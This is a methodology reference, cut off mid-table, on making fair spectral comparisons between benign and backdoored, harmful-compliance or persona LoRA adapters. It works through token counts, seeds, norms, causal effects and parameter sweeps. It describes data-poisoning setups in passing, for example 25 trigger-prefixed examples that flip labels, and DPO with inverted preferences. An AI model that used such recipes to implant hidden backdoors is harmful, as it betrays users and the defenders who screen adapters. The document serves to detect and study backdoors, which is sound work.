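Suppose a researcher has 1,000 benign examples with 20-token answers and 1,000 harmful examples with 300-token answers. Every prompt has 50 tokens, each batch has 10 examples, and the loss covers only the answers. The table compares a 200-step harmful run with three possible benign runs.

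| | Harmful run | Benign, equal steps | Benign, equal total tokens | Benign, equal loss-bearing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Examples drawn | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Passes | 2 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Total tokens | 700,000 | 140,000 | 700,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Loss-bearing tokens | 600,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |

No benign run matches the harmful one on every row. Raising the benign batch size to 150 would equalise the number of steps and loss-bearing tokens, but the benign adapter would still be trained on each example 30 times.

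The best quantities to fix are the number of steps, the batch size and the number of distinct examples, which together determine the number of passes over the data. The size of Adam's steps depends little on the size of the gradient, so a step on 3,000 answer tokens moves the weights about as far as a step on 200. But the extra tokens make the gradient less noisy, so successive steps point in similar directions more often and can add up to a larger update.

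The researcher should therefore report the token counts for both groups and test whether the gap affects the spectra, for example by training a second benign group on 300-token answers for the same 200 steps. If the two benign groups have similar spectra, answer length probably doesn't explain the difference from the harmful group. If their spectra differ, the long-answer group is the fairer comparison. Collecting benign answers of the right length from the start is simpler.

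The number of passes over the data can confound comparisons even within one group of adapters. Paul trained some adapters on 200 examples with a batch size of 8 for between 50 and 2,000 steps, or 2 to 80 passes. The update norms grew with the number of steps, but the adapters trained for more steps also saw the same examples far more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of longer training from that of heavier repetition.

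### Packing, truncation and the loss mask

Training length can differ even when the step count and dataset size match. Packing, for example, can cause this by joining several short examples into one long sequence to save computing time. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a sequence holds 29 of the benign examples above or 5 of the harmful ones. If each batch contains 10 packed sequences, 200 steps cover the benign data 58 times and the harmful data 10 times. Packing shrinks the gap in loss-bearing tokens from fifteenfold to about 2.6-fold, but the benign group is then trained on almost six times as many examples, counting repeats.

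Truncation cuts off whatever exceeds the maximum length. A limit of 256 tokens would leave the benign examples whole and remove the last 94 tokens of every harmful answer, including the marker that teaches the model to stop. Truncation could also delete a trigger near the end of a long prompt.

The loss mask determines which tokens count toward the loss. If the trainer computes the loss on prompts as well as answers, the gap in the example falls from fifteenfold to fivefold, but the benign adapter spends most of its training learning to predict prompts. Training on prompts would also teach a poisoned adapter to write the trigger text itself, which could change its spectrum even if no backdoor formed. The safest check is to count the unmasked tokens in the batches that reach the model, since default settings differ between training libraries.

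### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Equal token counts don't make two training methods comparable. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour one over the other. Its loss for a pair is

−ln s(βm), with s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here m is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, minus the same change for the rejected answer. The constant β is often 0.1.

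A token late in a DPO run isn't equivalent to one in a supervised run. Each DPO example contains two answers, and training pushes down the probability of the rejected one. Pairs also lose influence as the model learns them, because each pair's gradient is weighted by s(−βm), where s is the sigmoid function and m is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's, measured relative to the reference model. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 once βm reaches 3. Adam restores some of the lost step size, but the pairs that the model hasn't yet learned dominate the direction of the update.

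Paul trained the benign adapters by supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers and the harmful ones by DPO with the preferences inverted, so the training method changed along with the behaviour. A closer control would train the benign adapters by DPO on the same pairs with the original preferences, which keeps every token identical and changes only which answer is labelled as preferred.

In this control, m starts at zero for every pair, so swapping the labels exactly reverses the initial gradient. If both runs share the initial A, the first batch and the dropout masks, their first updates are ΔW₁ and −ΔW₁, which have the same singular values. Any difference in the spectra must develop later, as one direction turns out to be easier for the model to learn than the other.

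Theory also suggests that longer training may not change every spectrum in the same way. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses four idealised runs at large rank. After a short start-up period, the expected effective rank rises at each step in one run and falls in the other three. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how the spectra of Paul's adapters will change, because the total change may be tiny relative to the rank and DPO isn't among the methods in the paper's title.

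### Adding or replacing examples

A researcher can implant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a clean dataset or by replacing clean examples with them. Lelle adds them, as described earlier. The table compares the two methods for that experiment with 25 poisoned examples.

| | Clean | 25 added | 25 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 546 | 571 | 546 |
| Distinct clean examples | 546 | 546 | 521 |
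| Passes | 5.86 | 5.60 | 5.86 |
| Poisoned examples drawn | 0 | 140 | 147 |
| Clean examples drawn | 3,200 | 3,060 | 3,053 |

Adding poisoned examples to the clean data keeps the number of distinct clean examples constant, while replacing clean examples with poisoned ones keeps the dataset size and the number of passes constant. The choice hardly matters at this level of poisoning, but it matters more when half the dataset is poisoned. Training then draws a clean example about 1,600 times with either method, but there are 546 distinct clean examples with adding and only 273 with replacing, so replacing trains the adapter on each clean example twice as often.

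Training for a fixed number of passes instead of a fixed number of steps makes the step counts differ when the datasets differ in size. With 25 examples added, 5.86 passes take about 209 steps rather than 200.

Giving the benign group 25 extra examples of its own closes the remaining gap. The content of those examples should depend on what the comparison is meant to test.

### Choosing the benign group

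"Benign" only means that an adapter lacks the behaviour under study. Four kinds of benign group are common or easy to construct, and each isolates a different effect.

| Benign group | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Same task without the poisoned examples | The poisoned examples as a whole, including the trigger text and the wrong answers |
| Same prompts with harmless answers | The content of the answers, if their length and style match |
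| Trigger present with an unchanged answer | The link between the trigger and the changed answer |
| Unrelated tasks | No single effect, only whether the behaviour stands out from ordinary variety |

Lelle's clean adapters learn the same task without the poisoned examples. A spectral difference between the clean and poisoned adapters could therefore come from the backdoor, the RFC citations in the prompts, or the contradictory labels on malicious prompts.

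To isolate the backdoor, Lelle could add the same 25 prompts to the clean set with the citation in front but the correct label. Both groups would then train on the same prompts, with 571 examples each. Another control could give 25 malicious prompts the wrong label without a citation, to measure the effect of the contradictory labels alone.

For harmful compliance, the natural control is to answer the same dangerous prompts with refusals. Refusals are usually much shorter than instructions, so the token counts will again differ unless the researcher writes longer refusals. The base model may also refuse these prompts already, leaving the benign adapter little to learn, a problem the next section discusses. For a persona, the control data can pair the same prompts with neutral answers of similar length. A second control group trained on a harmless persona, such as a cheerful one, would help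 separate the effect of the particular trait from the effect of adopting any consistent style.

For each base model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrate their detector on benign adapters trained on unrelated tasks, with 50 adapters from each of eight datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, question answering, code and sentiment. This variety suits a defender who must screen a repository, but it makes it harder to find out why poisoned and benign adapters differ, since answer length and subject can vary along with the poisoning. If the poisoned adapters came from only some of the tasks, a classifier could succeed partly by recognising the task.

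### Do benign tasks have different spectra?

If benign tasks already produce very different spectra, a difference between the spectra of one benign task and one harmful task means little. Evidence from adapters trained at equal settings is limited.

Singh (2026), in *SpectralLoRA*, trained adapters for two small language models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, on four tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection. All the adapters used rank 8, α of 32, 5,000 training examples and seed 42. Singh split each update into wave-like patterns with a discrete cosine transform and measured what share of the coefficients held 90 per cent of the energy. The average share ranged only from 31.1 to 34.5 per cent across the eight combinations of model and task, and Singh calls it a near-universal constant.

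That 3.4-point range is wider than it sounds, at nearly a fifth of the gap between two reference cases. An update with a single, random-looking singular direction would need about 26 per cent of the coefficients, and an unstructured random matrix would need about 44 per cent. Singh found that this measure closely tracks the concentration of singular values across layers, with a correlation of 0.91. But the study used one seed, so task differences can't be told apart from chance, and the paper lists no learning rate or number of steps.

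Magnitude seems to vary more. In *RSRA* (2026), the size of LoRA updates relative to the original weights ranges fourfold, from 0.0045 to 0.0181, across three sentence-pair tasks and seven types of module. Some of that range comes from differences between modules, so it's an upper bound on the effect of task in those runs. Xie and Alanwar's four benign tasks, described earlier, also differed by up to 30 percentage points in the share of matrices with intruder dimensions.

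Using published adapters to fill out the benign group can introduce further mismatches in training settings. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) uses rank 16, α of 32 and dropout of 0.05 for every task, but changes the learning rate and batch size between tasks where necessary. *SEQR* (2025) trains adapters on ten tasks with 1,000 examples each and three random seeds, but tunes the learning rate separately for each dataset. Adjusting the learning rate for each task is sensible for getting good performance, but in a spectral comparison it mixes the effect of the task with that of the learning rate.

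A researcher who uses unrelated tasks for comparison should train adapters on several of them at identical settings, then compare the behaviour's effect on the weight spectra with the spread among those tasks. Even fifty adapters trained on one benign task can't show how much the spectra would differ for another.

### Paired seeds

Random choices also affect an adapter, and pairing removes some of that variation. Each pair has one benign and one behavioural adapter, which start with the same initial A matrix and, where possible, train on their data in the same order. The researcher then trains more pairs, each with a new initial A.

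In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on classification and summarisation, using either the same or different seeds to initialise A. Adapters for different tasks had very similar A matrices if they shared a seed, but even two adapters for the same task had A matrices with little in common if their seeds differed. The initial A was so important because A barely changed during training, while B changed much more and was less sensitive to the seed.

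Every input direction of ΔW lies in the space spanned by the rows of A, so if A changes little during training, the seed largely determines which input directions the adapter can use. For two independent rank-16 adapters on a module with 4,096 inputs, the typical cosine between these spaces is about 0.06. Low similarity between the input directions of a benign and a harmful adapter may therefore be due only to their different seeds.

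The opposite error is to give all the adapters in one group the same seed. Paul used seed 42 for the DPO adapters and varied seeds for the benign ones. A classifier could then detect traces of the initialisation from seed 42 as well as the effects of training.

Two runs with the same seed will still start with different A matrices if one program draws extra random numbers before it creates A. It's safer to create A once, save it and load it into both runs. *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (2026), a study of adapters trained separately by several clients, is a good model for the rest of the procedure. It compares clients that share an initial A in each module with clients that draw their own, and sets B to zero in both cases. Its RoBERTa experiment resets the dropout seed after creating the adapters, so that creating them can't change the later dropout masks.

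Shuffling 546 examples and 571 examples with the same seed gives two unrelated orders, so sharing a seed does not match the data order. A researcher can instead shuffle the clean examples once and insert the poisoned examples, or their controls, at fixed positions. This is easy when each poisoned example replaces a clean one. Adapters trained on unrelated tasks have no common data order, so they can share only the initial A matrix.

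Results are also easier to interpret when each random choice has its own seed. In Lelle's experiments, one seed controls the initial weights, the data order and which prompts become poisoned examples. With 18 to 22 poisoned examples, success rates varied widely between seeds, which Lelle attributes to the choice of prompts. That's plausible, but the initial weights and data order also changed between seeds. Keeping the prompts fixed while varying the initial A would test the explanation.

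Freezing A and training only B goes further than pairing, because A then stays identical throughout training rather than only at the start. *SEQR* found that adapters with a fixed A shared across tasks were about as accurate as adapters that each learned their own. However, results from frozen-A adapters may not carry over to ordinary adapters, which train both matrices.

Even a perfectly matched pair of adapters is only one observation. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how results from a single seed can mislead, although it measured task performance. With seed 42, increasing the training set to 2,600 examples appeared to reduce the error score from 0.049 to 0.035, a difference of 14 test items. When averaged over three new seeds, the scores for the different training set sizes ranged only from 0.0397 to 0.0407. In the original runs, the change from 2,000 to 2,348 examples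 had looked statistically significant because its confidence interval covered uncertainty about the test items but not about the seed.

The same mistake is easy to make with spectra. An adapter with 196 modules provides 196 spectra, but they all come from one training run and don't replace additional seeds. (Lelle's 7B adapters, discussed later, show how large the seed effect can be.)

### What else must be equal

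The remaining settings are easy to overlook, especially if different people trained the two groups.

| Setting | What to match | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version and any quantisation (compression to fewer bits) | ΔW is a change to one particular set of weights |
| Target modules and layers | The full list of matrices with an adapter | Modules share the work of changing the model |
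| Precision | Number format of the base model, adapter and optimizer state | Rounding can erase small updates |
| Dropout | Rate and, within pairs, the random masks | Dropout adds noise to the gradient |
| Batch size | Examples per step, across all devices and accumulated batches | Larger batches give less noisy gradients |
| Text processing | Prompt template, system prompt, maximum length, packing and loss mask | They change what the model sees and learns |
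| Saved checkpoint | The same step in every run | Choosing the best checkpoint gives runs of different lengths |

The choice of target modules can affect the comparison even if the analysis covers only one of them. Paul trained the query and value matrices in all 28 layers, while Lelle trained seven kinds of matrix in every layer. The update to a query matrix may need to be larger when only the value matrix is trained alongside it than when six other matrices are. Comparing query spectra between such adapters would therefore not isolate the effect of the behaviour, even if both had rank 8.

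Numerical precision can affect weight updates late in training. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If the trainer stores the adapter only in bfloat16, rounding usually erases updates smaller than about 0.00006 to weights of that size. A learning rate that falls linearly from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to zero is below that level for the last 30 per cent of the run, so some weights may stop changing before the run ends. Keeping a higher-precision copy of the adapter avoids this problem.

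The effective batch size can depend on several configuration fields. Lelle's 16 examples per step come from a listed batch size of 4 and gradient accumulation over 4 batches. A benign run with a listed batch size of 16 and no accumulation would match this, but a listed batch size of 4 with no accumulation would give only 4 examples per step.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) matches settings in this way, though it studies validation loss rather than spectra. It varies rank from 8 to 128 with α fixed at 32, and every run uses the same kinds of target module, no dropout, α/r scaling and AdamW. Because α is fixed, γ falls from 4 to 0.25 as rank rises, so a list of matched settings should record γ as well as α.

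## Should adapters share the same settings or learn their behaviours equally well?

Two adapters can share every setting, the same amount of data and the same initial A matrix, yet after training one may show its behaviour every time while the other barely shows it. A researcher can accept this difference or train the slower behaviour for longer, but then the settings would no longer match. Researchers can choose from four criteria for a fair match, depending on the question they want to answer.

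| What is equal | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Does teaching this behaviour change the spectrum under one recipe? | The recipe may only half teach one behaviour |
| Search effort, with settings tuned for each behaviour | Do spectra differ when developers train each behaviour well? | The settings differ again |
| Outcome, meaning validation loss or behavioural success | Do spectra differ between adapters that work equally well? | Training length or another setting differs |
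| Update norm | Do updates of the same size differ in shape? | Training itself produces the norm |

The invented examples below, and any calculations without a cited source, are this reference's own.

### Identical settings

The researcher fixes the settings before training starts, so the behaviour can't influence them. If the groups then differ across enough seeds, the training data caused the difference. Anyone can check that the settings match by comparing configuration files.

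Identical settings don't guarantee a matched comparison. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes training one set of adapters to make a model misaligned and another to realign it, with the same LoRA, optimizer, batching and seeding settings. But the researchers merged each misaligned adapter into the base model before training the second one, so the two updates start from different weights.

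The larger problem is that the same settings can suit one behaviour better than another. Lelle's 30 poisoned adapters differed only in their seeds and in the number of poisoned examples. Attack success is the share of malicious prompts that an adapter labels benign when the trigger is present, and its mean still ranged from about 31 per cent with 15 or 16 poisoned examples to 94 per cent with 24. A "poisoned" group can therefore mix weak backdoors with strong ones.

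### Settings tuned separately

A shared learning rate can unintentionally favour one group. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with nine variants and found that the best learning rate differed between methods, in one case by a factor of ten. After they tuned each method, the best scores were within 1 to 2 per cent of each other. Of the 64 earlier papers they surveyed, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. Their study compared training methods rather than behaviours, but a backdoor and a persona could also need different rates.

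Equal search effort usually means an equal number of trials. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, every optimizer gets 100 trials on each of two datasets and 50 on each of two others, all at a fifth of the full training length. The researchers then retrain the best configuration at full length with three seeds and report the resources used by the whole search.

Running the same number of tuning trials may still not mean putting in the same tuning effort. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compares two search ranges for AdamW, one inside the other. With 20 trials each, the narrower range gave better results on every task. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) favours a separate range for each optimizer but concedes that the effort of choosing one is hard to quantify. The number of trials matters too. In the 200-trial searches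 of *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

The search also makes spectra harder to compare, because it selects settings only by how well the adapter learns its behaviour. Learning rates that give almost the same accuracy can produce very different numbers of intruder dimensions, as described earlier. If five learning rates all produce a perfect backdoor, a tiny difference in score decides which one is used, and that nearly arbitrary choice affects the spectrum. A fixed rule, such as taking the lowest learning rate within one percentage point of the best score, would at least treat both groups alike.

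Tuning the settings separately for each behaviour makes most sense for a defender's question, since people who publish adapters presumably tune them. But it is a poor way to find out whether the behaviour itself changed the spectrum.

### Equal outcome

Comparing adapters that learned their behaviours equally well can rule out the explanation that they differ because one learned less. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgets less of a model's original training than full fine-tuning does, but LoRA also learned the new tasks less well. Shuttleworth and colleagues later compared models that were equally accurate on the new task and still found less forgetting with LoRA at ordinary settings, so weaker learning couldn't be the whole reason.

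It is harder to say when a backdoor and a persona are equally well learned, because an attack success of 95 per cent and a sycophancy score of 95 per cent are not the same amount of learning. Validation loss, the loss on held-out examples, doesn't solve this, because one-word answers and long answers have different losses from the start. One workable definition is that both adapters have made the same share of their possible improvement. For each behaviour, the researcher measures the base model's score and the score after a long pilot run, then stops training at, say, 90 per cent of the distance between them.

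Benign adapters have no special behaviour to match, so they have to be matched on how well they do their ordinary task. In Lelle's experiment, accuracy on that task was close without any adjustment. A clean adapter classified 95.7 per cent of ordinary test prompts correctly, and the poisoned groups averaged between 94.5 and 96.8 per cent.

In Shuttleworth and colleagues' runs, intruder dimensions kept accumulating after test accuracy had stopped improving, so checkpoints with the same accuracy can have different spectra. The researcher should therefore take the first checkpoint that crosses the threshold.

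### An invented example

Suppose a backdoor reaches its full success rate after 100 steps, while a persona needs 400. Both adapters have rank 4 and a constant learning rate, and the researcher saves checkpoints during training. In one module, the backdoor's singular values are 2, 1, 1 and 1 at step 100; 4, 2, 1 and 1 at step 250; and 6, 2, 1 and 1 at step 400. The persona's are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 at step 100 and 4, 2, 1 and 1 at step 400.

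| Comparison | Backdoor: norm, stable rank | Persona: norm, stable rank | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 100 steps | 2.65, 1.75 | 1.58, 2.50 | Backdoor larger and more concentrated |
| Both at 400 steps | 6.48, 1.17 | 4.69, 1.38 | Backdoor larger and more concentrated |
| Equal success (100 and 400 steps) | 2.65, 1.75 | 4.69, 1.38 | Backdoor smaller and less concentrated |
| Equal norm (250 and 400 steps) | 4.69, 1.38 | 4.69, 1.38 | No difference |

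None of these rows contains a mistake. At 100 steps the persona adapter is undertrained, and at 400 steps the backdoor adapter has had 300 more steps than it needed. When both are trained to equal success, the persona adapter gets four times as many steps. If each step contains 2,000 tokens, it trains on 800,000 tokens and the backdoor adapter on 200,000. It also makes four times as many passes over a dataset of the same size and undergoes four times as much total weight decay.

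In this example, backdoors therefore produce more concentrated updates than personas when the adapters are trained equally long, but not when they work equally well. Readers of a paper that reported only one of these comparisons could not know that the other has a different result.

### Equal norm, and total and direct effects

In the example, both updates become more concentrated as they grow, and their spectra have the same shape at equal norm. The best reason to match on norm is that it tests whether the spectra differ in shape beyond what their sizes would lead us to expect.

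To control for norm, the researcher has to compare checkpoints that reached the same norm in training. Rescaling the finished adapters to a common norm won't work, because shape statistics ignore scale. Plotting stable rank against norm over each full run is more informative, since the two curves might agree at one norm and differ at another.

Whether to match on norm depends on which effect the researcher wants to measure. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the choice with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which can themselves cause thrombosis. The pill's total effect includes both routes, while its direct effect is its effect with pregnancy held fixed.

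For adapters, let Y be a shape statistic such as stable rank and Z the norm, and let x stand for training with the behaviour and x* for benign training. Pearl's definitions then become

total effect = E(Yₓ − Yₓ*)

controlled direct effect at norm z = E(Yₓ,z − Yₓ*,z)

where E is the average over runs and the subscripts show what the researcher sets. In the total effect, the norm takes whatever value training gives it. If a backdoor needs a larger update, the larger norm is part of the backdoor's effect, and matching on norm removes that part. If the statistic is the Frobenius norm itself, matching makes the difference zero by construction. Lelle's poisoned adapters differed from the clean ones mainly in norm, so this kind of matching would have removed most of the finding.

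Behaviours may well need updates of different sizes. In emergent misalignment, training a model on harmful examples from one subject makes it harmful on many others. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* compares this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model gives harmful answers only on the subject it trained on. The general solution had a lower training loss, even after the researchers accounted for the updates' norms. If the two updates had equal norms, the model would probably learn the narrow behaviour less well.

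A direct effect is also hard to estimate. Pearl notes that an experiment can estimate the controlled direct effect if it randomises both the treatment and the intermediate variable, which here is the norm. But a researcher can't directly assign a norm to an ordinary training run. They have to change the learning rate, the number of steps or some other setting, and these affect the shape of the spectrum independently of the norm.

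Picking out finished adapters whose norms happen to match is worse, because it conditions on a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the treatment may have changed. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) is a standard account and shows that the bias can be of any size and in either direction.

In their own experiment, they told some participants, chosen at random, that Donald Trump had named a state judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Support for keeping the judge in office fell by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Among participants who felt ideologically close to the judge, however, support appeared to rise by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing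 about it.

Selecting adapters by norm can go wrong in the same way. If poisoning usually enlarges the update, a poisoned adapter and a benign adapter with the same norm may both be unusual. The poisoned one may have a smaller update than most poisoned adapters, perhaps because its backdoor is weak, while the benign one may have a larger update than most benign adapters.

Equal-outcome comparisons have a milder version of this problem if every run stops when it reaches the threshold, because slower seeds then train for longer. A better method is to use a few pilot seeds to find the typical number of steps for each behaviour, fix those numbers, and train new seeds for the main comparison. Individual adapters will vary in success, but their training length won't depend on their own results.

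### Checking that the behaviour took hold

Whichever criterion the researcher uses, every adapter needs a behavioural test. One of Lelle's adapters was trained on five poisoned examples but had an attack success rate of zero, so calling it "backdoored" would be wrong. Results can also vary with the seed. On the larger 7B model, three adapters, each trained on five poisoned examples, had success rates between 3 and 58 per cent.

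Wrong labels make real differences look smaller. Suppose a statistic perfectly separates adapters with working backdoors from benign ones, but 30 per cent of the adapters labelled "backdoored" have no backdoor and score like benign adapters. The AUC then falls from 1.0 to 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Poisoned and benign adapters both need tests with and without the trigger, because a model may give the attacker's answer for a reason other than a backdoor. For a persona or harmful compliance, the base model's score is also needed to show that training changed anything. Counting unreadable answers separately also helps. Lelle counts them as successful attacks, which is sensible for a security filter but could make an adapter that merely breaks on long prefixes look backdoored.

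Deleting the adapters that fail may bias the comparison. Social scientists often do something similar when they drop participants who fail a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants took in the experimental material. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, show that this can bias the comparison even when both groups fail at the same rate, because different kinds of people may fail in each group. The risk of bias is greater when fewer participants pass.

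Suppose a researcher trains 20 pairs of poisoned and benign adapters, with a shared seed in each pair. Half the seeds lead to an update norm of 4 and half to a norm of 6, whether or not the adapter is poisoned, so both groups have a mean norm of 5. The backdoor takes hold only with the seeds that lead to larger updates. If the researcher deletes the ten poisoned adapters whose backdoors failed, the poisoned mean rises to 6 while the benign mean stays at 5, a 20 per cent difference caused entirely by the deletion.

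In this example, the seed alone determines both the norm and the success, so deleting the benign partners as well would fix the problem. In real runs, the choice of poisoned examples can also matter, and it doesn't affect the benign partner, so deleting whole pairs is only a partial solution.

The safer analysis keeps every adapter in the group it was trained for. As Aronow and colleagues explain, this gives a valid estimate of the effect of assigning the treatment, which here means training on the poisoned data. The researcher can also analyse the successful adapters separately, as long as the paper reports how many failed. If the failed adapters' spectra differ from the benign ones as much as the successful adapters' do, a working backdoor can't be the cause of the difference.

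A training recipe that rarely fails is even better. With 23 or 24 poisoned examples instead of about 20, Lelle's success rates averaged above 90 per cent and varied little between seeds. Researchers can find such a recipe with a few pilot runs.

### Which comparison to report

The primary comparison should use identical settings, because this measures the total effect of teaching the behaviour and doesn't depend on how training turned out. The second should compare adapters that have learned their behaviours equally well, with training lengths set beforehand from pilot runs. A paper should report both, along with the success rate of every group. Some research questions also warrant comparisons with separately tuned settings or equal norms, but these shouldn't replace either of the first two.

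When behaviours need different training lengths, each length needs its own benign group. In the invented example, the researcher would compare the 100-step backdoor adapters with benign adapters trained for 100 steps, and the 400-step persona adapters with benign adapters trained for 400. Settings then match within each comparison, and both behaviours are fully learned. If the benign adapters' spectra are also more concentrated at 400 steps than at 100, training length explains at least part of the gap between the backdoor and persona spectra.

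If the difference has the same direction in the primary and secondary comparisons, unequal learning is unlikely to explain it. If the directions are opposite, the paper should report that the result depends on how far training went, and shouldn't describe either direction as a property of the behaviour.

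## How can a sweep of settings show that a spectral difference is robust?

A comparison at identical settings tests only one configuration. If poisoned adapters have a lower stable rank than benign ones at LoRA rank 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the difference might not appear at LoRA rank 32 or at half the learning rate. A sweep checks this by repeating the matched comparison at several configurations. Uncited examples and calculations are this reference's own.

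Researchers who call a difference robust may be making any of three claims:

- The difference exists at one configuration and is too large to come from the random seeds.
- The difference keeps its sign across configurations, even if its size changes.
- One numeric threshold works across configurations, so that a stable rank below 2.1, for example, always indicates a poisoned adapter.

A spectral difference can have the same sign at every setting even when no single threshold works across them. In Lelle's rank sweep, a norm statistic was higher in the poisoned adapters than in the clean ones at all three ranks, but a threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Someone studying how a behaviour changes the weights mainly needs a consistent sign, but a defender who doesn't know how an adapter was trained needs a threshold that works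 across settings.

### The protocol

1. Write down the primary statistic, its expected direction and the decision rule.
2. Choose the configurations.
3. At each configuration, train several pairs of adapters. The two adapters in a pair share a seed, and only one learns the behaviour.
4. Test every adapter for the behaviour.
5. Subtract the benign adapter's statistic from its partner's.
6. Report the result for every configuration.

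Writing the claim down first prevents the researcher from picking whichever statistic happens to separate the groups. Paul fixed the hypotheses and success criteria for the spectral analysis before making any adapters, and those for the behavioural tests before running the tests. One criterion required harmful compliance to exceed the benign average by at least ten percentage points. Paul also defined in advance what would count as a negative result.

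A small pilot can help researchers choose the statistic and its direction, as long as the main analysis excludes the pilot adapters. Each base model may need its own pilot, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the direction can flip between models.

Each pair in the sweep should have a new seed. Reusing the same three seeds at every configuration would make the configurations easier to compare, but the whole sweep would then have only three independent starting points. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible, including the sampling of data. The researcher can therefore also draw new poisoned examples for each pair. If every poisoned adapter trains on the same 25 poisoned examples, even hundreds of adapters can't show whether another 25 would have the same effect.

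Every configuration needs the behavioural test because settings affect how well an adapter learns a behaviour. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle's backdoor worked 53 per cent of the time at rank 8 and every time at rank 16. A smaller spectral difference at rank 8 could therefore reflect a weaker backdoor. Pilot runs should include the configurations where the behaviour is likely to be weakest.

Magnitude statistics are best compared by subtracting their logarithms. A norm difference of 0.2 is 10 per cent of a norm of 2 but only 3 per cent of a norm of 6.5, and norms can vary that much within a sweep. Shape statistics can be subtracted directly. The sizes of their differences are hard to compare between ranks, because the statistics' maximum values depend on rank, but the signs are comparable.

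Reporting every configuration means including those where training failed. In Chen and colleagues' sweeps of a small Llama model with α/r scaling, learning rates slightly above the best one made training diverge, so a sweep may well contain failures. Readers also need the raw statistics, not only a summary score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues summarise their sweep of layers and ranks with a composite score that has four parts, each rescaled to its range across the tested configurations. Adding one configuration can therefore change the scores of all the others.

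### Choosing the configurations

Suppose a researcher varies four settings: rank (8, 16 or 32), scaling convention (α/r or α/√r), peak learning rate (0.5, 1, 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁴) and token budget (200 or 800 steps). A full grid of every combination has 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 configurations. Training each configuration on two behaviours, poisoned and benign, with three seeds per behaviour requires 288 adapters.

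A smaller design starts from a central configuration, such as rank 16, α/r scaling, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 200 steps, and changes one setting at a time. Testing two other ranks, one other scaling convention, three other learning rates and one other token budget brings the total to 8 configurations and 48 adapters. Computing time falls by a larger factor than the number of adapters, because half of the runs in the full grid are long ones. The smaller design takes 13,200 training steps, about an eleventh of the full grid's 144,000.

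The smaller design misses interactions, in which the effect of one setting depends on another. For example, poisoned adapters might have a lower stable rank at the central settings, and also when only the rank is changed to 32 or only the learning rate is changed to 4 × 10⁻⁴, but a higher one when both are changed. The smaller design would miss this reversal because it never tests that combination. Such interactions are plausible because the settings jointly determine the size of the update.

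A few corner configurations, which change several settings at once, offer some protection. Four would be enough to cover the extremes:

- Two combine the lowest learning rate with 200 steps, one at rank 8 with α/r scaling and one at rank 32 with α/√r.
- Two combine the highest learning rate with 800 steps, one at rank 8 with α/√r scaling and one at rank 32 with α/r.

If the difference changes sign at a corner, the researcher can find out which combination of settings caused it by moving back towards the centre one setting at a time.

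Adding a second weight decay coefficient to the sweep may have almost no effect. When the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a coefficient of 0.1 shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by only 0.2 per cent in the central configuration. A coefficient of 1 shrinks it by 2 per cent there and by 15 per cent in the long runs at the highest learning rate. The researcher could therefore add one central configuration with a coefficient of 1 and use the same value in the two high-rate corners.

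| Design | Configurations | Adapters | Adapters with a second benign task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 48 | 288 | 432 |
| Full grid with two decay coefficients | 96 | 576 | 864 |
| One setting at a time | 8 | 48 | 72 |
| One at a time, plus decay | 9 | 54 | 81 |
| One at a time, plus decay and four corners | 13 | 78 | 117 |

The last column allows for a placebo comparison, described below. For most studies, the 13-configuration design is a reasonable compromise.

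A researcher could also give each pair its own randomly chosen configuration, as Eilertsen and colleagues did with their image classifiers. The 78 adapters in the last row would then cover up to 39 configurations instead of 13, which gives a better estimate of the average effect over the whole range. But with one pair per configuration, the researcher can't tell whether an unusual result came from the settings or the seed.

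### A worked example

Suppose a researcher collects 20 benign and 20 poisoned adapters trained at four different learning rates, with all other settings the same. Most of the benign adapters were trained at low rates and most of the poisoned ones at high rates. The researcher then trains matched pairs at each rate. For simplicity, assume that the collected adapters have the same averages as the matched ones at each rate.

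| Learning rate | Collected adapters: benign, poisoned | Norm: benign, poisoned | Norm difference | Stable rank: benign, poisoned | Stable-rank difference |
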